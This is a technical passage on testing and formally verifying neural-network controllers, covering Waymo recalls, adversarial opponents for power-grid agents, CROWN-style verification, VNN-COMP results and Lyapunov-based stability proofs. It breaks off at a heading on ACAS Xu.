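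The flooded-road recall of May 2026 followed an incident on April 20, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The car's sensors and perception networks had worked, and the fault lay in what the car did next. A monitor that checked only for perception errors would not have detected a problem. The same is probably true of the school bus incidents, since the cars had stopped for the buses or were already slowing down.

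As an interim remedy for flooding, Waymo shrank its cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This can be a good response to a dangerous worst case because it works before the driving software is fixed, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. CBS News reported that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

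### Opponents that search for a failure

Unlike roadworks or floods, an attacker aims at the controller's weaknesses. Researchers can imitate an attacker by training a second program as an opponent. Much of this work on power grids uses Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions started by the French grid operator RTE. An agent has to keep a simulated grid running by switching lines, rearranging the connections inside substations and adjusting generators. The run ends in a blackout if overloaded lines trip and the grid can no longer supply its customers.

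In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2021), Omnes, Marot and Donnot tested competition agents against an opponent that disconnected lines according to a fixed policy. The synthetic grid was about a third of the size of a standard 118-bus test system. Some agents that had been trained against an opponent prepared the grid for the loss of a line before it happened, as human operators do under the N-1 rule.

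A fixed opponent does not adapt to the agent's weaknesses, though. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues trained the opponent as well. The general idea is to freeze the agent's policy π and use reinforcement learning to find the attack policy ν that leaves the agent with the lowest expected reward:

$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi, \nu\Bigr],$$

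where rₜ is the agent's reward at time step t. For the opponent, the frozen agent is simply part of the simulated grid, and every run shows it a little more about which attacks do damage. Pan and colleagues successfully attacked several agents that had won L2RPN competitions. The attacks worked when the opponent could use the agent's internal workings and also when it could not. Retraining agents against the opponent made them more robust.

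These results are dated and concern particular agents in a simulator, but they show that a winning competition score is poor evidence of how an agent will cope with an intelligent opponent. A successful attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because a better opponent might do more.

For the same reason, it is hard to show that newer agents are more robust. An agent trained against one opponent may beat it easily and still lose to a new opponent trained to beat that agent. A fair comparison would train a new opponent against each agent, using the same computing budget. Otherwise, a higher score against an old opponent may only mean that the agent has learned that opponent's habits.

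Learned traffic signals have a similar weakness because they rely on counts of waiting cars, which may be wrong. If a faulty detector or falsified data indicates a long queue on an empty side road, the controller may hold a busy main road at red. A simulation that uses only accurate counts will not show how much delay this can cause.

### Which failures a larger test set would have caught

Of these failures, the school-bus fault is the most likely to have been caught by more testing. A single software release introduced it, and Waymo saw a case on the road about a week after the release became widespread. If a car drove off too early in one of every 100 encounters with a stopped bus, a tester who ran 300 varied encounters would have about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Each encounter would have to last long enough for the software to determine that the car was in the way,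 because a test that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a success.

More tests would probably have caught the floodwater fault too, if some had included deep water on a fast road. The car could already detect the water, so even a few such tests might have shown that it slowed without stopping.

For roadworks, the variety of the tests matters more than their number. The cars drove past ramp closure signs in April, passed between cones in May and entered another closure in November, after two rounds of corrections. Thousands more tests with the April signs might not have revealed the problem with the cones. A larger set that varied the signs, cones, lighting and surrounding traffic would probably have caught some of these failures, but nobody can list every way a road crew might close a lane.

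Testing single cars, however many times, would not have caught the blackout failure, because a car that waited for confirmation was doing what Waymo had designed it to do, and the assistants normally answered promptly. Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages, but those had not exceeded the assistants' capacity. A simulation of the whole service, with some 800 cars, dark signals across a third of the city and a realistic number of assistants, could have revealed the problem. Simply comparing how many requests the fleet would send per minute with how many the assistants could answer might also have revealed it.

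A larger random sample would probably miss the damaging combinations that a trained opponent finds. A tester would need to search for them deliberately and repeat the search whenever retraining changed the agent.

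## Computing the worst output of a trained network

A trained opponent can show that a controller fails, but it may find no failure even when one exists. Neural-network verification instead uses the network's weights to calculate a limit that the output cannot exceed for any input in the operating domain.

### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and the output

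$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x),$$

and suppose that y must not exceed 0.5. A tester who tries inputs from 0.3 to 0.7, where the system spends nearly all its time, never sees an output above 0.4. The true maximum is 1, at x = 0 and again at x = 1.

The simplest way to get a ceiling is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's activation has the same range, so the sum is at most 2. This ceiling is valid but is twice the true maximum, because it adds the first neuron's largest value, reached at x = 1, to the second's, reached at x = 0.

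Splitting the domain at 0.5 removes the error. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first neuron is off and the second is at most 1, so y is at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half. Running the network at x = 0 gives y = 1, so the worst-case output is exactly 1.

In a real network, nobody can pick the right split by eye, so a program has to search for it.

### The exact method

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a yes-or-no variable can choose between them. This turns the search for the worst output into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be the number that enters a neuron and h its activation, and suppose z lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. The "big-M" encoding of the neuron is

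$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge z,\quad h \le u\,b,\quad h \le z - l\,(1-b),\quad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

If b = 0, the third constraint forces h down to 0 and the neuron is off. If b = 1, the fourth constraint forces h down to z and the neuron is on. In each case the bound l or u makes the other of these two constraints too loose to restrict h.

For the two-neuron network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, and the solver maximizes h₁ + h₂. There are four combinations of on and off. The neurons can be both on or both off only at x = 0.5, where y is 0. The maximum is 1 with only the first neuron on, at x = 1, and also 1 with only the second on, at x = 0.

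A network with 150 neurons has about 10⁴⁵ combinations. The solver avoids checking most of them by using branch-and-bound. It lets some of the b variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper bound on the violation for a whole group of combinations. If that bound is below a violation already found, the solver discards the group. Otherwise it fixes another b at 0 or 1 and tries again. Tight values of l and u lower the upper bounds, so the solver can discard groups sooner. The problem is still NP-hard, so no known method avoids very long running times on every network.

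### Faster bounds from straight lines

Linear bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line passes through zero with any slope from 0 to 1. Combining these lines layer by layer gives linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output in terms of its inputs. A short formula then gives the maximum of the linear upper bound over a box of inputs. CROWN, the verification method that Giraud and colleagues used, works this way.

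In the two-neuron network, the upper lines are x for the first neuron and 1 − x for the second. They add up to 1, so this method finds the true maximum without any splitting. Unlike interval arithmetic, it accounts for the fact that one neuron rises as the other falls.

The choice of slope α can greatly change the bound. The faulty network for the two-generator town sets generator A to h₁ − h₂, with h₂ = ReLU(0.9d − 90), so an upper bound on A requires a lower bound on h₂. With α = 0, the lower bound on h₂ is 0 and the upper bound on A is 150 MW, which gives the crude overshoot estimate of 50 MW. With α = 1, the lower bound on h₂ is 0.9d − 90, so A is at most 0.1d + 90. At the highest demand this is 105 MW, which matches the true overshoot of 5 MW. A refinement called α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient descent, much as training finds good weights.

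Even with the best slopes, the computed upper bound can exceed the true maximum. The expression ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) is always zero, but a verifier that encloses the two neurons separately can't prove an upper bound below 0.5. If the limit were 0.25, the verifier would return "unknown" because it couldn't determine whether the network breaks the limit.

A further version, β-CROWN, closes such gaps by branch-and-bound. It picks a neuron and treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. In each case the neuron follows a single straight line, so it no longer adds to the gap. In the expression above, both neurons are off when x is below 0.5 and cancel each other completely when x is above 0.5. The verifier keeps splitting until every case passes or it finds an input that breaks the limit. It would always reach an answer with unlimited time, but in practice it often runs out of time first.

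### From a yes or no to a number

These verifiers return yes or no to a condition, such as whether y stays below 0.7 for every x. To find the size of the worst violation, Giraud and colleagues run the verifier inside a binary search, which keeps a lower and an upper bound and repeatedly tests the midpoint.

For the two-neuron network, the search could start with a floor of 0 and the interval ceiling of 2. The verifier first proves that y is at most 1, so the ceiling drops to 1. It then checks whether y is at most 0.5 and finds a counterexample at x = 0, where y is 1. The floor rises to 1, matching the ceiling, and the search ends.

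When the verifier runs out of time, the search also raises the floor, even though it has found no counterexample. If the verifier timed out on every threshold below 1.4, the search would end just above 1.4 with a valid ceiling but no counterexample to support the floor. A verified bound from a search with timeouts therefore does not show that any input produces an output close to that bound.

### What sampling missed on power grids

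Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) say that their paper, *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, gave the first worst-case guarantees for neural networks that set generator output. They used the exact method on seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses. For each grid they drew 100,000 demand patterns, with every load between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and trained five networks with three layers of 50 neurons. They then compared the worst violation among those patterns with the worst that the solver found over the whole domain. The figures below are averages over the five networks, in megawatts.

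| Grid | Generator limits, sampled | Generator limits, solver | Line limits, sampled | Line limits, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 buses | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 buses | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

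Sampling gave a good estimate of the worst case on the smallest grid, which has three loads, but greatly underestimated it on the large ones. On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was nearly 33 times the worst in the samples, and the worst generator violation was almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. On the 57-bus grid, the solver found no demand pattern in the domain that would overload a line.

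In about half of the trained networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the one generator whose output the network does not set. This generator makes up the difference between total demand and the output of all the others, so their errors add up in its output. If ten generators are each off by 10 MW in the same direction, this one is off by 100 MW.

The worst inputs lay at the edge of the domain. When Venzke and colleagues cut 8 percentage points off each end of the load range on three of the grids, every worst-case figure fell below a fifth of its original value. An engineer can therefore reduce these worst cases by training a network on a wider range of loads than it will face. Tightening the bounds and finding both worst violations took about five minutes on average on a laptop.

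The worst-case results were much better for cost than for safety. On the five grids with up to 118 buses, the network's settings exceeded the optimal cost by at most 3.8% of the cost of running the grid at full load. On the 118-bus grid, however, a single generator's setting could differ from the optimum by more than two and a half times that generator's full range. For the two largest grids, the solver could not finish these comparisons with the optimum within three hours.

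The word "exact" needs some caution here for two reasons. Venzke and colleagues used a simplified linear model of the grid that holds voltage magnitudes constant. They also saved time by fixing 56.5% of the neurons as always on or always off because they had never switched in the samples. An input outside the samples might switch one of them, and the solver could then miss a worse violation. The solver's figures are still much better evidence than the sampled ones, but they depend partly on the samples, which the method was meant to avoid.

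### Training against the worst case

Giraud and colleagues dropped the simplified grid model and tested two network designs on four grids, with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The power network sets each generator's power and voltage, and a conventional solver then works out the voltages and currents in the rest of the grid. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus directly, and short formulas then give all the currents and generator outputs. The voltage network was 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the conventional optimiser, while the power network was 40 to 140 times faster.

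Giraud and colleagues could verify every limit for the voltage network, but only the generator limits for the power network. The solver behind the power network is iterative, and linear bounds can't be propagated through it.

This requires bounds on products, because power is voltage times current. During training, they enclosed each product between flat surfaces, known as McCormick relaxations. For example, if the voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the current between 0 and 2, the product at the midpoint is 1, and the relaxations bound it between 0.9 and 1.1. Narrower voltage and current ranges give tighter bounds. For the final verification, they used GenBaB, an extension of branch-and-bound that can split curved functions as well as ReLUs.

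CROWN's ceiling changes smoothly enough with the weights for training to push it down. For each class of limits, such as generator power, Giraud and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar\nu_i,$$

where ν̄ᵢ is the ceiling on the violation of limit i over the whole domain, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An ordinary penalty acts only at the training examples, whereas this one covers the inputs between and beyond them.

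The table shows violations of the generators' power limits in pu. In each cell, the first number is the worst violation among the 5,000 test patterns and the second is the verified bound. The true worst case lies between them.

| Grid | Power network, ordinary | Power network, worst-case training | Voltage network, ordinary | Voltage network, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 to 2.37 | 0.00 to 1.31 | 0.10 to 68.89 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
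| 118 buses | 0.00 to 6.06 | 0.00 to 1.14 | 1.21 to 70.98 | 1.48 to 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.00 to 29.73 | 0.00 to 16.50 | 3.80 to 171.85 | 3.70 to 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.00 to 38.86 | 0.00 to 4.11 | 0.75 to 3,820 | 0.76 to 4.66 |

For the power network, training against the worst case lowered the verified bound by about 45% on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids and by more than 80% on the other two. The paper's text gives a reduction of at least 55%, but that figure seems to be the share of the bound that remained. The bounds on generator voltage fell further, to 0.10 pu or less on every grid and to zero on the 118-bus grid.

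The largest bounds mostly reflect the verifier's limitations. On a 100 MW base, 3,820 pu would be 382,000 MW, or about 29 times the entire load of the 793-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large bounds to the time limits, which were 300 seconds on the two largest grids, and to the looseness of the linear enclosures. They also verified the networks on smaller and smaller domains, down to loads very close to 80% of nominal. The power network's bounds fell almost to zero, but the voltage network's bounds stayed large. On a domain that small, running the network once would nearly give the true worst case, so most of the remaining bound must have come from looseness.

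A drop in the verified bound after training can therefore mean either that the network has become safer or that it has become easier to verify. On the 57-bus grid, the voltage network's verified bound fell from 68.89 to 0.73 pu, while its worst test violation rose from 0.10 to 0.30 pu. The true worst case may well have improved, but these figures would also fit a network that got slightly worse. The engineer does know the worst case more precisely than before, because it now lies between 0.30 and 0.73 pu.

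Some violations are certain because they occurred in the test. After worst-case training, the voltage network still violated a generator limit by 3.70 pu on the 300-bus grid. On the same grid, the power network's settings overloaded a line by 1.20 pu after ordinary training and by 1.77 pu after worst-case training. The worst-case training had penalised only violations of the generators' own limits. No one has verified an upper bound on the line overload.

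The voltage network gave the strongest result for power lines. On the 57-bus grid, its verified bound on line overloads fell from 10.96 pu to zero, so no load pattern in the domain leads it to predict an overload. The proof covers the currents calculated from the predicted voltages, which correspond to slightly different loads from the real ones, so the real currents will differ a little. On the 793-bus grid, a voltage violation of up to 0.35 pu remained possible. Operators usually keep voltages within about 0.1 pu of nominal, and Giraud and colleagues accept that this bound may have to come down before widespread use.

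The extra training did not measurably increase the power network's generating cost or training time. For the voltage network, training took between 12% and 42% longer, and cost optimality fell by up to 2 percentage points on two grids, stayed the same on one and rose on another. On the 793-bus grid, the average match between the real power demand at a load and the demand implied by the predicted voltages also dropped from 89.5% to 84.9%, although the total for the whole grid stayed within about 1.3%.

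The penalty also averages over all limits, so it can be small even when a few limits are badly violated. In the voltage network for the 118-bus grid, the verified violation was below 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the generators but 10.83% for one of them. Penalizing the largest ceiling might work better, because grid operators care about the largest violation.

### How large a network can be verified

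Each year, VNN-COMP tests verification tools on questions about networks that other researchers supply. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported results for seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above.

Verifying small networks has become much faster. One standard test uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original verification took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a time limit of less than two minutes per problem.

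α,β-CROWN solved 63 of 69 verification problems for networks that set generator output and had up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. But each problem covered only small changes around a single load pattern with a known solution, which is much easier than covering every load from 60% to 100%.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN resolved all 18 questions about the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 125 of 200 questions about two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. A neuron that can't switch anywhere in the domain behaves linearly and adds little computation, so a huge network on a tiny domain may be easier to verify than a small network on a wide one.

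The image domains were tiny. For the vision transformers, each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, which excludes fog, dirt on the lens or an added traffic cone. Networks can fail even over small domains. In 45 questions about networks that read traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found pixel changes that broke the required classification in 43 cases, and it proved none of the 45 safe. Such results can help find weaknesses in a car's perception, but they are far from a guarantee for driving.

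The next competition's results were due in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the best tools may now do better than these figures.

Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. In the 2025 competition, one set of 50 questions contained only networks with a deliberately hidden violation, but NeuralSAT declared 12 of them safe and CORA declared 18 safe. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a limit on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. An engineer can guard against rounding differences by proving a slightly stricter limit than the real one. To catch bugs, the competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

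### What the proof leaves out

Venzke and colleagues capped their operating domain at 100% of maximum load because above that level the optimiser often had no solution, and the operator would have to cut off some customers. This limit is sensible for a study, but it excludes the emergencies in which a bad setting would do the most damage.

The proof also relies on the numbers that reach the network, which may be wrong. Suppose the town's demand is 140 MW but a faulty meter shows 100 MW. A perfect network would set generator A to 100 MW and generator B to zero. This would respect A's limit, as proved, but leave the town 40 MW short.

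A change in the grid's layout invalidates only some proofs. If a line trips, a bound on a generator setting that comes straight from the neural network still holds, because the network's inputs and weights are the same. But power now takes a different route through the grid, so a bound on the current in another line no longer holds. Both studies kept the layout fixed. To match the N-1 rule on Venzke and colleagues' 300-bus, 411-line grid, an engineer would have to repeat the line-current proof for up to 411 further layouts.

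These proofs also cover one decision at a time. It is harder to prove that a long series of decisions keeps the physical system safe, because each decision changes the next input.

### Why verification needs the weights

Every method described above needs the network's weights. For example, MATLAB, an engineering program, has included an interface to α,β-CROWN since its first release of 2026. The interface takes the network file as input, according to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. Someone who can only send inputs to a controller and read its outputs can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

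SobolBox, a tool in the 2025 competition, treats the network as a black box. It samples the network's inputs evenly, searches locally around the highest and lowest outputs, and declares the network safe if it finds no violation. It answered 57 of the 69 questions about generator-setting networks without a recorded error. On a set of 1,080 questions about text classifiers, however, it declared 795 safe, while α,β-CROWN found violations in 647 of the 1,080. At most 433 could have been safe, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong, and a user would have had no way to tell which ones.

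Access to a controller's internals therefore matters before deployment, even if the operator later monitors only its inputs and outputs. A grid operator that buys a learned controller could ask for the weights, or have an independent assessor run the verification at the supplier's premises. The agreement would also have to cover updates, because retraining changes the weights and the old bound no longer applies. Repeating the verification after each update would take little time for a network as small as those on the 57-bus grid, with a limit of 100 seconds per bound.

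## Proving that the controlled system stays safe over time

An error that is harmless once can cause a failure when it recurs, so bounding each output is not enough to prove that the system stays safe.

### How small errors build up

Suppose a single number x describes the physical system, such as how far a voltage is from its target. At each step,

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1,$$

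where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. The safety property is that |x| never exceeds 1. Without control, any deviation grows by 20% per step. The rule u = −0.7x would keep it small. A network trained to copy this rule makes an error e(x) that depends on the state, so u = −0.7x + e(x) and

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + e(x_t) + w_t.$$

If the error is always 0.45 and the disturbance always 0.1, the first step takes the state from 0 to 0.55, well inside the safe range. The next three steps take it to 0.825, 0.963 and then 1.031, which is outside the range.

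If |e(x)| is at most 0.4 for every x in the safe range, this can't happen, because

$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.$$

A state that starts in the safe range then stays there forever. A verifier can compute the bound on e, since e(x) is the network's output plus 0.7x.

A small average error does not prove that the system stays safe. Suppose e is 0.9 when x is between 0.19 and 0.20, and zero everywhere else. Averaged evenly over the safe range, the error is 0.0045, about a ninetieth of the permitted 0.4. But five disturbances of 0.1 in a row take the state from 0 to 0.194, and a sixth takes it to 1.097, outside the safe range. Random testing would hardly ever produce such a run.

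The proof must also account for how the action depends on the state. A verifier that uses only the ranges of x (−1 to 1) and u (−0.7 to 0.7) has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.7, although the rule would give u = −0.7 there. Even for a network that copies the rule perfectly, this verifier would bound the next state by 2, when the true limit is 0.6. One step later, the bound is 3.9 and the true limit is 0.4. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls this compounding a fundamental challenge for networks in feedback loops.

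### Three methods of proof

The most direct method computes the reachable set, meaning every state the system can enter. Let f be the equation of the physical system, π the controller, and R₀ the set of starting states. Then

$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x,\pi(x),w) \;:\; x \in R_t,\ w \in W \,\},$$

where W is the set of allowed disturbances. The system is safe up to step T if none of the sets R₀ to R_T contains an unsafe state. In the example, with a perfect network and any start in the safe range, the limits on |x| are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, falling towards 0.2. With a real network, a program usually has to enclose each set in a slightly larger one, using linear bounds like CROWN's and splitting the set into pieces to keep the enclosure tight. The proof normally covers a limited time. If some R_{t+1} fits inside R_t, however, the state can never leave R_t again.

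A barrier function B describes a boundary that the state cannot cross. It has to satisfy three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every starting state},\\
&B(x) > 0 \ \text{ for every unsafe state},\\
&B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x,\pi(x),w)) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } w \in W.
\end{aligned}$$

In the example, B(x) = |x| − 1 works whenever the network's error is at most 0.4. If every state inside the boundary leads to another state inside it after one step, the system stays inside for all time. Finding a suitable boundary is the hard part. For a car approaching a wall, "the distance is above zero" fails, because a fast car just short of the wall can't stop in time. The boundary has to allow for the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

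A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like quantity that must fall until the system reaches its target x*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions as

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x) \quad \text{for all } x \ne x^*.$$

A ball in a bowl behaves like this because friction takes away its energy until it rests at the bottom. In practice, the verifier checks the conditions only over a limited domain, so the engineer looks for a level c such that every state with V(x) ≤ c lies inside that domain. A system that starts in one of these states stays among them and returns to the target. These states are therefore a proven part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the system returns to the target. If they also respect every safety limit, V − c is a barrier function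 too.

A persistent disturbance prevents V from falling to zero. In the example, with V(x) = |x| and a network error of at most 0.1, the next value of V is at most 0.5|x| + 0.2, which is below |x| only when |x| is above 0.4. The proof therefore shows only that the state moves towards the band between −0.4 and 0.4, not where it settles.

With either kind of function, proving safety over time means proving that an inequality holds at every point of a domain. Li and colleagues can therefore combine the controller, the physical equations and V into one formula and check it with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition.

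### How large the verified systems are

In recent work, V is usually a second neural network trained alongside the controller. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, first trained both networks roughly, then searched for states where V did not decrease and retrained on them until the search found no more. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. After the first stage, every simulated run in their check ended with the pole balanced, but verification failed in all five repetitions of the training. After the second stage, verification succeeded in all five.

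Verification became much harder as the number of state variables grew. The cart and pole have four: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning rate. The table shows the strongest check that each of four systems passed.

| System | State variables | Strongest check passed | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Proof that V falls throughout the region, except very near the target | about 4 seconds |
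| Pole on a cart | 4 | The same proof | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that the state can't leave an inner region | 58 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million simulated runs, all of which converged | no proof |

For the six-variable drone, Li and colleagues estimated a region of attraction about 150,000 times larger than the best earlier method did. But they checked the full region only by searching for counterexamples, and proved only that the drone stays inside a smaller region. For the 12-variable drone, longer searches often still found states where V did not fall. Such states rule out a proof with this V, but the drone may still be stable.

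Other recent work covers systems of similar size. Yang and colleagues (2024) and Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) had already trained controllers for the six-variable drone. Both methods treat time as a series of separate steps, so the condition contains no derivatives and is easier to check. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, added bounded disturbances and tested six systems, including the same drone. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a formal proof for a three-variable system that holds an iron ball at a set height. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) makes V positive by design, so the verifier has less to check, but leaves larger systems to future work.

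Power grids are larger than any of these. In a simple model, each generator adds two state variables, its angle and its frequency, so the 57-bus grid's seven generators alone would add 14.

One way to verify a large system is to divide it into parts and reuse proofs for parts that are alike. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) does this for vehicle platoons, groups of drones and microgrids. In a platoon, string stability means that a disturbance, such as one car braking, does not grow as it passes from car to car. For a platoon that mixed automated and human-driven cars, reusing existing controllers cut the verification time from 236 to 61 seconds. The savings depend on the parts being alike, which is more plausible for identical cars than for the generators of a national grid. According to *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid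 Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026), no earlier work had produced certified neural controllers for large interconnected systems whose parts cooperate to stay safe and stable.

### Replacing unsafe actions

Instead of training a network and then trying to prove it safe, an engineer can correct each action before it reaches the physical system. In the example, an action keeps the next state within the safe range for every allowed disturbance if

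$$-0.9 - 1.2x \;\le\; u \;\le\; 0.9 - 1.2x.$$

At x = 0.8, the action must be between −1.86 and −0.06. If the network proposes 0.2, the guard replaces it with −0.06, the nearest safe action, which keeps the next state at or below 1. The guarantee holds for any network, even an untrained one.

It does require that a safe action always exists. If the actuator could only deliver values of u between −0.2 and 0.2, no available action would be safe at x = 1, where u has to be −0.3 or lower. The engineer could then guarantee safety only if the system starts with x between −0.5 and 0.5.

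Donti, Roderick and colleagues, whose microgrid experiment showed how badly an unguarded network can do in the worst case, built this correction into the network. They first compute a linear controller together with a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix of fixed numbers. The safe actions at state x are those for which V falls fast enough under every allowed disturbance:

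$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \{\, u : \dot V(x) \le -\alpha V(x) \ \text{ for every allowed } w \,\}.$$

V̇ is the rate at which V changes, and α sets the required speed. The linear controller's own action is always in this set, so the set is never empty. The guard then projects the network's action onto the set by choosing the nearest point in it. In the simplest case, a single ReLU can do this. Because the projection is part of the network during training, the network learns to perform well with the guard in place.

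Donti and colleagues also ran tests with a pole on a cart and with a drone moving in a vertical plane. The table gives the losses (lower is better) for networks trained by reinforcement learning. The last column gives the loss under the most damaging disturbance that a search found for each controller.

| System | Controller | Average loss | Loss under the worst disturbance found |
|---|---|---|---|
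| Pole on a cart | Linear, proved stable | 10.2 | 42.2 |
| Pole on a cart | Network without guard | 7.2 | 172.1 |
| Pole on a cart | Network with guard | 8.4 | 16.3 |
| Drone | Linear, proved stable | 13.8 | 64.8 |
| Drone | Network without guard | 7.7 | 137.6 |
| Drone | Network with guard | 8.3 | 26.5 |

For both the cart and the drone, the guarded network performed better than the linear controller on average and in the worst case. The guard raised the network's average loss by 17% for the cart and 8% for the drone. When Donti and colleagues trained the network with full knowledge of the drone's equations, the guard raised the average loss much more, from 2.5 to 11.0.

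As the microgrid showed, the guarantee covers only stability, so a limit on voltage or current needs its own proof.

### Grid controllers that are stable by construction

A network's form can also guarantee stability, so that no choice of weights can break it. Cui (2024), in *Structured Control and Learning for Sustainable Power Systems*, did this for the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to a grid. When a power station trips, the grid's frequency drops, and inverters can help by quickly supplying more power. For bus i, the frequency deviation ωᵢ follows

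$$M_i\,\dot\omega_i = p_i - D_i\,\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

Mᵢ is the generator's inertia, pᵢ is the net power fed in at the bus, Dᵢ is the natural damping and uᵢ is the inverter's response. The sum is the power that flows to neighbouring buses, which depends on the differences in angle θ between the buses.

Cui proved that the grid returns to a single steady state if each response uᵢ is zero at ωᵢ = 0 and always rises with ωᵢ. Energy explains why. If the grid settles at its nominal frequency, its stored energy changes at the rate

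$$-\sum_i \bigl(D_i\,\omega_i^2 + \omega_i\,u_i(\omega_i)\bigr).$$

A response that increases with ωᵢ and is zero when ωᵢ is zero has the same sign as ωᵢ, so the second term can only remove energy, as friction does.

A ReLU network can satisfy this condition for every set of weights that training can produce. For example, the response to a positive deviation ω could be u(ω) = 2 ReLU(ω) − 1.5 ReLU(ω − 0.1). Its slope is 2 up to a deviation of 0.1 and 0.5 beyond that, so the response always rises with ω. Training can change the slopes and the point where the slope changes, as long as each slope stays positive. A mirrored set of neurons handles negative deviations.

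In simulation, Cui's controller had an 11% lower loss than the usual linear response. The loss combined the largest frequency deviation with the control effort. A network without the restriction also reached a reasonable loss in training, but it made the simulated grid unstable.

This proof needs no search over states, so it works for a grid of any size. It also does not depend on the grid's layout or on the exact values of inertia and damping. After a line trips, the proof still applies if the remaining lines can carry the power, but a bound on line currents would have to be recomputed.

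The theorem also assumes lossless lines, constant voltages and an immediate response, and requires connected buses to start less than 90 degrees apart in angle. It sets no limit on the starting frequencies but seems to need one, because two generators with very different frequencies could swing past 90 degrees before damping slowed them. Even in a stable system, the frequency could briefly fall low enough to trigger automatic disconnection of customers. Cui's training penalises large deviations but doesn't rule them out.

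For voltage, the restriction is on how steep the response may be. At a single bus, let v be the voltage deviation and X the effect of a unit of control on the voltage. If the controller changes its output by kv at each step, then

$$v_{t+1} = (1 - Xk)\,v_t,$$

and the deviation shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2/X. With X = 0.5 the limit is 4. A slope of 5 would turn a deviation of 0.02 into −0.03 and then 0.045. Cui extended this limit to many buses and built it into the networks, which gave an average cost 18% below that of the best linear controller. Unlike the frequency result, this proof depends on X, so the engineer needs to know the grid's lines well enough to set the limit.

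### Collisions with ACAS Xu

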